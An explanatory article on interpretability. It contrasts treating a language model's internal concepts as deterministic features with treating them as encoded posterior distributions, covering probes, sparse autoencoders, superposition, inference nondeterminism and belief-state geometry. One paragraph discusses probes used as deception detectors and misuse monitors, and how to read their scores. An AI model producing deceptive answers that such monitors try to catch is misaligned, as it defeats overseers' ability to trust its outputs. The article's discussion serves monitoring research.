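# Deterministic features or stochastic posteriors: two ways to model a neural network's internal concepts

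## What it means for a concept to be a feature or a posterior

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of arithmetic. It learns its weights, the constants in that arithmetic, from examples. A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers at every layer. Interpretability researchers look in these numbers for concepts such as the French language, a negative tone, or the river sense of "bank".

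Researchers describe a neural network's internal concepts in two main ways. They may treat a concept as a feature, a definite quantity that the network computes from its input. Or they may treat it as something the network has to infer from incomplete evidence, in which case the network's internal numbers represent a probability distribution over the possibilities, called a posterior in Bayesian statistics. The labels "deterministic" for features and "stochastic" for posteriors fit poorly, for reasons that take some vocabulary to explain.

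### From a prompt to a sampled token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. One forward pass takes the tokens of a prompt and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at a given layer as the vector for the token itself plus everything that earlier layers have added. Some of these additions come from attention modules, which bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "bank" can depend on the word "river" ten words before it. An activation is the vector at one layer and position for one input.

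Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the last steps with toy numbers. The context is "refund order please", and the model can continue in four ways: look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask for clarification or deny the request. The final activation is the vector (1.0, 0.5). Each candidate also has a learned vector. To score a candidate, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant. Looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.5. The other scores are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Chance enters only at the next step, when the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the candidate whose part of the interval contains it. A draw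 of 0.70 falls between 0.637 and 0.839, so the model escalates the case.

With fixed weights, everything the network computes before the next token is drawn is ordinary arithmetic, so the same tokens give the same activations. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is inactive in normal use. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, that routing depends on the data and isn't random. The draw itself is optional, because greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

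Activations can still differ between two runs of the same prompt, for two reasons. First, each drawn token joins the context for the next pass, so the runs can soon be processing different texts. Second, computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of an activation, and that order can change with the number of requests that serving software groups into a batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations. For identical prompts, changing the batch size and numerical precision altered 0.076% of the probes' verdicts. At 32-bit precision, changing only the batch size altered none out of 201,960. Token probabilities are a little more sensitive. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation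 between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise is unintended, and the token draw is the only randomness that the designers of a standard language model put into its ordinary use.

### Features, probes and steering

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Identifying a concept may require context; their example is "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation must both predict the concept's presence or expression and be causally relevant to it.

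In practice, the structure is usually a direction. If φ is the direction and h is the activation, the dot product φ·h approximately measures the feature's strength, and adding a multiple of φ to h should change the model's behaviour accordingly. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" is also applied to single neurons, to directions and to the nodes of circuits, the sub-networks behind a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word is used both for a component inside the network (the vehicle) and for the property of the input that the component stands for (the content). Below, "feature" means the computed quantity and "concept" means what it stands for.

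Papers describe a feature's value in different ways. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature's activation measures how strongly a pattern is present in the input. In *Position* (2025), a paper about sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions), an interpretable feature is one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Neither a degree of presence nor a yes-or-no value is a probability.

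To find a direction for the river sense of "bank", a researcher can collect sentences in which the word's sense is clear and record the activation at "bank" in each. The researcher then fits a linear probe, which is a set of weights that gives high scores to the river sentences and low scores to the rest. Many probes also pass the score through a function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1, so the result looks like a probability whatever the activations contain.

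A good probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the network, which means adding the direction to the activation during a forward pass and watching the output. If the model starts writing about mud and reeds, the direction has some effect on what the network computes.

### Latent variables and Bayes' rule

The writer of "They met at the bank after the rain" had one sense of "bank" in mind, but a reader sees only the words. That sense is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helped produce what the reader observes.

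Reasoning about it starts from a prior, the probability of each sense before the other words come into consideration. The likelihood is the probability of those other words on the assumption that a given sense was meant. The posterior is the probability of the sense once the words are known, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(river | words) = P(words | river) × P(river) / P(words)

The denominator is the total over both senses, which makes the posteriors sum to one. Suppose that "bank" means a riverside one time in five, and that people are six times as likely to write the rest of this sentence about a riverside as about a branch office. The river sense gets 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, the money sense gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the posterior for the river is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6.

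The same calculation is simpler in odds. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives posterior odds of 6 to 4. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so −1.4 for the prior plus 1.8 for the evidence gives about 0.4.

Neuroscientists have applied these ideas to brains for decades. Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021), in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits*, model how a barn owl locates a sound from the delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. The delay is the latent variable, and its prior is flat over the range that the size of the head allows. The posterior is broader when the sound is noisier, and Dehaene and colleagues use its variance to measure uncertainty. They recover the whole posterior from the pattern of activity across their model neurons on a single trial. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature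 of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* uses the term "posterior coding" for the general hypothesis that sensory neurons encode posterior beliefs over latent variables. Treating a language model's concept as a posterior extends this hypothesis to an artificial network.

### Four meanings of 0.6

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the sentence about the rain, applies a readout for "river bank" to the activation at "bank", and gets 0.6.

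The number may be an intensity that measures how much riverside content the activation holds. Its scale is then a convention, and the researcher could multiply it by ten without losing information. A high value for one feature also need not lower the value of another. In a sentence about a bank's branch office on the waterfront, the river feature and the money feature could both be 0.9. Nor does a middling value have to mean uncertainty. The bank of a concrete canal is certainly not a financial institution, but it is not a typical river bank, and a value of 0.6 might reflect that.

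If 0.6 is the probability of the river sense, the other sense must have probability 0.4. The readout should also be calibrated, meaning that about six in ten of the many sentences for which it gives 0.6 concern rivers. It must also change correctly with new evidence. If the sentence continues with a clause that is four times as likely under the river sense as under the other, the odds rise from 6:4 to 24:4. The readout at the end of the longer sentence should then be about 0.86, whereas an intensity could take a different value.

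The number may also be an average. A researcher who leaves dropout switched on, or adds noise to the activations, gets a slightly different number on each run and may report the mean of a hundred runs. A mean of 0.6 could come from a hundred readings close to 0.6, or from sixty readings of 1 and forty of 0. In the second case, the 60–40 split is visible only across runs, not in any single activation. Neuroscience has a similar theory, neural sampling, which *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) counts among the three prominent proposals for how brains handle probability. On this hypothesis, neural activity represents samples from a probability distribution, so uncertainty appears as variability over time. Variability alone does not establish such a code, though, because faulty equipment can also produce variable readings.

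Finally, the uncertainty may be the researcher's. The activation may represent the river meaning unambiguously, but the readout is poor. Two probes trained on different halves of a small set of sentences might give 0.9 and 0.3 for the same activation, which average to 0.6. More labelled sentences would change that figure without changing the network.

### Three questions that come apart

Three questions underlie these four cases. The first is whether the computation is random, meaning that the same input gives different activations on different runs. The second is whether the activation, random or not, encodes a probability distribution over several possibilities. The third is how uncertain the analyst is about which direction or feature represents the concept.

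| What the 0.6 is | Does the activation vary between runs? | Does the activation carry probabilities? | Does the 0.6 reflect the researcher's doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intensity | No | No | No |
| A posterior probability | No | Yes | No |
| An average of noisy runs | Yes | Possibly | No |
| The output of a badly fitted readout | No | Possibly | Yes |

Whether a network is noisy, what its activations encode, and how sure a researcher is of the readout are separate questions. Adding noise makes the activations jitter, but it doesn't change whether they encode an intensity or a posterior. Ten thousand more labelled sentences could remove nearly all of the researcher's doubt about the readout, and the network could still encode a probability of 0.6 for a sentence that really is ambiguous. A network may also compute a definite quantity that nobody has yet located with any confidence.

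Methods for measuring uncertainty in language models differ in similar ways. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies them partly by what the researcher reads (a component's contribution to the residual stream, the hidden state, the token probabilities or the meanings of the outputs) and partly by what varies between repeated readings (the output, the weights, the input or nothing). Measuring the spread of one next-token distribution takes a single forward pass, while sampling twenty answers and comparing their meanings takes a pass for every token of every answer, with the weights held fixed.

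Bayesian neural networks treat the weights as random variables, and the posterior over those weights given the training data describes which networks the data support. The posterior in the "bank" example instead describes the possible meanings of one sentence, and a single network with fixed weights could represent it.

### How a fixed activation can hold a distribution

A deterministic program can compute a posterior. Someone estimating a river's temperature, for example, might start from a prior with a mean of 10 degrees and a variance of 4. The program takes a thermometer reading and the variance of the thermometer's error, and it returns the mean and variance of the posterior. For a reading of 16 and an error variance of 4, it returns 13 and 2. For the same reading from a worse thermometer, with an error variance of 12, it returns 11.5 and 3. The program has no random step, so the same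 inputs always produce the same pair, and each pair specifies a bell curve of possible temperatures. A neural network can also compute such a pair, and an activation that held the two numbers would be both a fixed function of the input and a description of a posterior.

Language models already produce a probability distribution at their last layer. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, one pass of plain arithmetic produces four probabilities. But that distribution is over tokens, and it doesn't imply that the middle layers hold a separate distribution over senses of "bank".

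Suppose "bank" in an ambiguous sentence means the riverside with probability 0.6 and the branch office with probability 0.4. If a particular next word has a probability of 0.05 under the first sense and 0 under the second, the right prediction for that word is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A model that predicts well therefore has to weight the two senses by their posterior probabilities, which is a reason to look for a posterior inside it. The model might compute the posterior, or it might have learned a shortcut that gives the same outputs. For artificial data from a known random process, researchers can calculate the correct posterior over the process's hidden state, called the belief state, and look for it in the activations.

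Even the geometry may not distinguish the two pictures. If a direction in the residual stream carried the log odds of the river sense, the projection onto it would be about 0.4 for the sentence about the rain. A researcher who thinks in features would call that the strength of the river feature, and one who thinks in posteriors would convert the same quantity to a probability of 0.6. Dehaene and colleagues discuss an analogous scheme for neurons, the linear probabilistic population code, in which a weighted sum of the neurons' activity gives the logarithm of the distribution.

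The two views are therefore partly compatible, because a quantity can be computed without randomness and still encode a posterior. To be a posterior, it must carry probabilities, unlike an intensity or a single best guess. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the encoded numbers behave as probabilities should, and which alternatives they cover.

For neural activity to represent a distribution, Haefner and colleagues require a mapping from activity to distributions, and later computations that are consistent with that mapping and with the rules of probability. Extracting a probability from an activation is therefore not enough. They point out that the retina's signals already hold information about probabilities, in the sense that Bayes' rule could extract it. Likewise, the words of a language model's prompt fix the posterior for anyone who has the right priors and likelihoods, so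 a powerful enough decoder could compute it from the text alone. A direction that tracks the odds of "river" is thus only a candidate for representing a distribution. If later layers treated a reading of 0.6 exactly like a reading of 0.95, the distribution would exist only in the researcher's decoder.

The difference matters in practice because, as Khatri notes, probes now serve as detectors of deception and monitors for misuse. Suppose a deception probe outputs 0.6 on a model's answer. If that is an intensity, the answer may simply contain a lot of talk about lying, as a summary of a spy novel would. If it is a calibrated probability that the answer is deceptive, someone should check the answer. If it is an average over noisy runs, someone should examine the individual readings before acting on the mean. If the probe fits badly, the remedy is better training data. Only a probability that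 the network itself carries and uses comes close to justifying the claim that the model has a credence of 0.6 (a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1). Even then, it is a separate question what else a state must do to count as a belief.

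## Concepts as fixed functions of the input

The deterministic reading treats a concept's value as something the network computes from the input and the weights alone. The model therefore computes the same value for "river" every time it processes the sentence about the bank and the rain. Researchers still have to find that value, and most tools for finding it assume that each concept has its own direction in activation space.

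### Directions that add up

The linear representation hypothesis can cover a whole activation as well as a single concept. The activation h is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is a direction, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input, because a sentence about a bank is rarely also about Byzantine art or meningitis.

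*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Early evidence was patchy. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Later work on a model trained on moves from the board game Othello showed how much a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of concept. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% in a middle layer.

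The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some of them that way. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 represents in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that some features follow a direction closely enough that, over a useful range, a larger value means more of the concept. The weak version is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that success with one concept in one model doesn't carry over to other concepts or models, and that the main theoretical results apply only to the last layer, whereas much of the practical work concerns middle layers.

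### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained on activations alone, whereas a probe also needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. The researcher records millions of activations at one layer and trains a small network to reconstruct each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

The encoder comes first. It subtracts a fixed offset from the activation x, takes the dot product with one learned vector per feature, and adds a bias. The result is a list of scores:

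a = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

Next comes selection. A Top-K SAE keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes any negative scores that got through:

z = ReLU(TopK(a))

A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each feature:

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Top-K therefore caps the number of active features, while JumpReLU lets it vary from input to input. In both cases the list z is the code. The decoder multiplies each value in the code by that feature's dictionary direction and adds up the results:

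x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the squared reconstruction error, ‖x̂ − x‖². With Top-K, the selection step already guarantees a sparse code. JumpReLU SAEs usually add a penalty on the number of active features, and older designs with a plain ReLU add λ times the sum of the values. This last penalty also shrinks the values. For a single feature of true strength f, with a dictionary direction of length one, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = f − λ/2. With f = 1.4 and λ = 0.4, the best z is 1.2.

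For example, a toy SAE with K = 2 might score the activation at "bank" 2.1 for finance, 1.4 for river, 1.3 for rain and −0.5 for French. Top-K keeps finance and river, so the code is (2.1, 1.4, 0, 0). A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 1 would also keep rain.

None of these steps involves a random draw, so the same activation always gives the same code. (Variational versions, which sample the code, give up this property.)

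### Ablation and circuits

Because the code is repeatable, a single pair of runs is enough to measure the effect of changing a feature. To ablate the river feature in the toy example, a researcher subtracts 1.4 times its direction from the activation and runs the remaining layers again. Nothing else in the computation has changed, so any difference in the output comes from that edit. Researchers can also amplify a feature. In the best-known case, amplifying a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet steered the model's answers towards the bridge.

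Circuit tracing extends this to several layers. It often uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activation. A feature in one layer adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. If the first feature has a value of 2 and the dot product of the two vectors is 0.4, the first contributes 0.8 to the second's score. If researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, they can add up these contributions and trace an output back to the words that led to it. *Position* cites a study of the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers, or after it has written the first line of a poem, as one of this approach's successes.

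SAEs have done less well on concepts that researchers name in advance. *Position* recounts a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE codes did no better than those trained on the raw activations. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. Interventions such as ablation are better evidence, though Shi and colleagues add that a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its original computation.

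### Interference that looks like noise

Residual streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the largest dictionaries have a million features or more. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Consider two directions u and v, each of length one, with a cosine of 0.2 between them. If the activation is h = f₁u + f₂v, a readout along u gives, in the formula from *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025),

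u·h = f₁ + f₂(u·v)

A second feature at strength 3 therefore adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the first reading. If u stands for "river" and v for "finance", a sentence with no river content can give a river reading of 0.6.

The error in the river reading is a fixed function of the input, so it is the same on every run, and averaging a hundred runs on the same sentence would still leave an error of 0.6. Across a thousand different sentences, the error varies with the finance feature, so the river readings scatter around their true values, which looks like measurement noise on a chart. A researcher who knows v can remove the error by reading along (u − 0.2v)/0.96 instead, which has a dot product of 1 with u and 0 with v. No linear readout can do this for every feature at once when there are more features than dimensions.

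How much overlap must there be? For d directions of length one in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest cosine between any two:

largest |cosine| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For a million features in 2,500 dimensions this comes to 0.02, a tenth of the figure in the example. But these small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* estimates the typical cross-talk from k active features in m dimensions at √(k/m) times the strength of one feature, which is 0.2 times for 100 active features in 2,500 dimensions. The estimate assumes that the directions are effectively random. A trained network may have less cross-talk if it gives features that often occur together directions that overlap less.

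Nonlinear decoders can do much better than linear ones when features are rare. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, this decoder explains 99% of the variance in each, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. So a linear probe's poor performance doesn't show that a concept is missing.

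The ReLU decoder fails when both features are active, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is active. No decoder can tell these two cases apart from h alone, so it can only go by how common they are. Both features are active on one input in 10,000, and neither is active on about 98 in 100. Decoding a deterministic activation can therefore require a probability judgement. The original features had definite values, and the uncertainty comes from knowing only h.

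### Features that fail to fire

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the texts that activate it most, but those texts don't show which relevant texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore measured how often a feature fires on new texts that resemble its activating examples. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten activated the feature.

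Most features fired on most of the new texts. But in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 most clearly interpretable features fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts don't seem to be the problem, since human judges who saw 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were very rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. In the test with 1,347 interpretable features, only 2,061 of an initial 10,000 features of all kinds had passed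 this filter.

Absorption is one known reason that an SAE feature can fail to activate on text about its concept. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the pressure for sparsity favours using only the algebra feature on a text about algebra, so the mathematics feature stays inactive even though the text is about mathematics.

Top-K selection creates another. In the toy example, suppose that a paraphrase lowers the river score from 1.4 to 1.38 and raises the rain score from 1.3 to 1.39. River drops to third place, and its value falls from 1.4 to 0. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in GPT-2. One feature held the last of 128 active places and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for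 those farthest from it. Raising K from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but cut the average sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497. An extra training term that keeps active features ranked above their rivals recovered about nine percentage points of sensitivity on new texts in GPT-2, but it didn't help in Gemma-2-9B.

The two papers disagree about what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that wider dictionaries hurt and more active features per input helped. In GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found that more active features hurt and width hardly mattered, at least up to about 12,000 features. In Gemma-2-9B, with K fixed at 64, they saw a small decline for rarer features, from 0.672 to 0.647, as the width grew from about 16,000 to 65,000. The measurements also differed, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE. The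 cause is unsettled, but both papers show that an inactive feature is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

For a given text, the feature either always fires or never does. A sensitivity of 0.5 therefore means that it fires on half of the relevant texts, not that it has a 50% chance of firing each time the same text is run.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts have more structure than a scale from less to more. Days of the week form a cycle, and colours vary in hue and lightness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curves and surfaces, known generally as manifolds, for such concepts in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the path from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday", the output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

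An SAE could capture a circle compactly, with a few directions that span its plane and together encode each day of the week. It could also tile the circle, with one feature for the stretch around Monday, another for the stretch around Tuesday, and so on. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including Top-K and JumpReLU, and found a messy mixture of the two. Reconstructing a curve took far more features than the curve has dimensions, and many of them overlapped. On the curve for years, some features fired for years with a particular last digit, while others fired for years in a particular decade.

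SAEs therefore preserve curved concepts but spread each one over a group of features, so no single feature corresponds to the whole concept. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with one SAE feature often works poorly, since changing one feature alone pushes the activation off the curve. It might also help explain why dictionaries differ between training seeds, as many different groups of features can cover the same curve. Some of these curves may encode predicted distributions, but whether they do is a separate question from whether an SAE can recover them.

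Curved representations are compatible with treating concepts as fixed functions of the input. The network still computes a definite position for "Wednesday" on the circle of days of the week, but a single number along one direction can't represent that position.

### The same prompt with different arithmetic

In deployed models, the input may not completely fix a concept's value. The main account of why is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines showed that variation in a language model's forward pass doesn't come from parallel threads on a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this common explanation,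 but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave results identical to the last bit.

The order of the additions changes with the size of the batch in which the server groups users' requests. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

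How often batching changes a model's output depends mostly on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 320 choices changed, or about 1%. In float16, which rounds less coarsely, 45 changed, and in 32-bit arithmetic none did. Running each text alone a second time changed no choices in any format. In an earlier float16 run, every change occurred where the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.05 of each other.

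A single changed token can change every token after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. With only 30 problems, each answer counts for 3.3 points, so 9 points is about three answers.

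The activation is therefore a fixed function of the input and the order of the arithmetic. Differences due to that order are tiny for most purposes, as Khatri's figures for probes suggest, but they could switch an SAE feature on or off if it is right at a Top-K cutoff. They also don't indicate the model's uncertainty. The 992–8 split over Feynman's birthplace reflects the mix of batch sizes on the server that day, and a different load could have given a different split with the same weights and prompt.

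### What a feature's magnitude can mean

When an SAE's "river" feature has a value of 1.4 on one sentence and 0.7 on another, the natural interpretation is that the first sentence contains more of whatever the feature responds to. Comparisons between values of one feature in one SAE are the safest kind. Even so, the values don't show that the first sentence contains twice as much, because the encoder's bias and any sparsity penalty shift them, so their ratio means little.

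Comparisons between features are weaker still, because a softmax over their values depends on an arbitrary scale. In the toy example, finance scores 2.1 and river 1.4, and a softmax over the two gives finance 67%. If we double every encoder score and halve every decoder direction, the SAE selects the same features and gives exactly the same reconstruction, but the values become 4.2 and 2.8 and the softmax gives finance 80%. Many SAEs fix the scale by giving every decoder direction a length of one, but this is a convention and does not make the values a measure of probability. The training loss also does not require the value of one sense to fall as the value of a competing sense rises.

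A researcher can still attach a probability to a magnitude by checking it against labelled sentences. If nine in ten sentences with a river value near 1.4 concern rivers, then 1.4 is good evidence of a river in text of that sort. In financial news, only one in five sentences with that value might concern rivers. The activation would be the same in both collections, so these probabilities describe the researcher's evidence and don't have to appear in the network's computation.

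## Belief states in networks trained on known random processes

To test whether an activation encodes a posterior, a researcher needs to know the correct posterior. Nobody can calculate, for example, the correct probability that "bank" means a riverside in a sentence from a novel. Researchers therefore train small networks on sequences from random processes they design, for which Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior after every symbol.

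### Updating a belief about a hidden state

The usual choice of process is a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and then either stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The observer's posterior over the current state is the belief state.

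Take a process with two states, A and B, which starts in either with probability 0.5. It emits the symbol x with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and otherwise emits y. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. If the first symbol is x, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | x) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The process may then switch, which pulls the belief back towards one half:

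0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

This is the prior for the second symbol. If that is also x, the belief in A becomes

(0.682 × 0.8) / (0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3) = 0.851

The order of the symbols matters because the process has had less time to switch since the later one. An x followed by a y gives 0.380, while a y followed by an x gives 0.506.

The process is random, but the belief isn't: two x's always give 0.851.

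For any number of states, one formula covers both the evidence and the possible switch:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. In the example, the rows of T⁽ˣ⁾ are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.375, 0.175). Its entries add up to 0.55, and dividing by this sum gives 0.682 and 0.318, as before.

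### Three states make a triangle

With two states, a single number between 0 and 1 specifies the belief, so the possible beliefs form a line segment. With three states, two numbers specify the belief, since the third probability is whatever remains. None of the three probabilities can be negative, so the possible beliefs form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. If the triangle has a height of one, the distance from a point to a side is the probability of the state at the opposite corner. Four states give a tetrahedron, and all of these shapes are called simplices.

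The best-known experiment, from Shai, Marzen and colleagues' *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), uses a three-state process called Mess3. Their version stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own letter (A, B or C) 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts at the centre and sees an A moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A leads to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), close to the corner, while a B instead leads to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

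Every point in the triangle is a possible belief, but an observer of Mess3 can reach only some of them. The update for the letter A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle towards one corner. The updates for B and C do the same towards the other corners. The latest letter therefore determines which of three overlapping small triangles the belief is in. The letter before it determines which of three smaller triangles inside that one, and so on back through the sequence. The reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

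### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in Mess3 sequences. Its residual stream had 64 dimensions and its context held ten letters. The training data contained no states or beliefs, only letters. After training, they ran every possible sequence through the network, recorded the activation a at the last layer, and calculated the exact belief b from the update formula. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that best satisfied

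b ≈ Wa + c

When they plotted the predicted beliefs, the fractal appeared, including much of its fine detail.

A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce a pattern that isn't in the activations, so the experiment included several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences kept the same fractal as the target but paired each activation with the wrong point. All the regression's predictions then collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so it evidently can't reproduce the fractal unless the activations contain the matching information.

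However, the network is trained to output next-letter probabilities, and in Mess3 the belief is an exact linear function of these probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that linear probes therefore cannot distinguish a network that represents beliefs about Mess3's state from one that represents only its next-letter predictions.

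Other processes do separate the two. Shai and colleagues describe one that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. Both observers give even odds for the next bit, but for the bit after that, the first is certain of a 0, while the second gives it a probability of one quarter.

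The test used a more complicated process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. If the network kept only next-bit predictions, its activations would be identical for belief states with the same prediction. But distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation that a fit explains), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

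This is better evidence for a posterior than the fractal, although no single layer contained the full geometry. It appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers into one long vector. The last layer needs only the information for the next prediction, so the network can discard other distinctions before then. The geometry also did not have to be linear. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear representation in trained networks is a result of training rather than a requirement of the task.

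### How attention departs from Bayes' rule

The exact update is sequential: the belief after the tenth letter depends on the belief after the ninth. A transformer layer processes all positions at once. At position d, an attention head adds the vector

c_d = Σ A_{d,s} v_s

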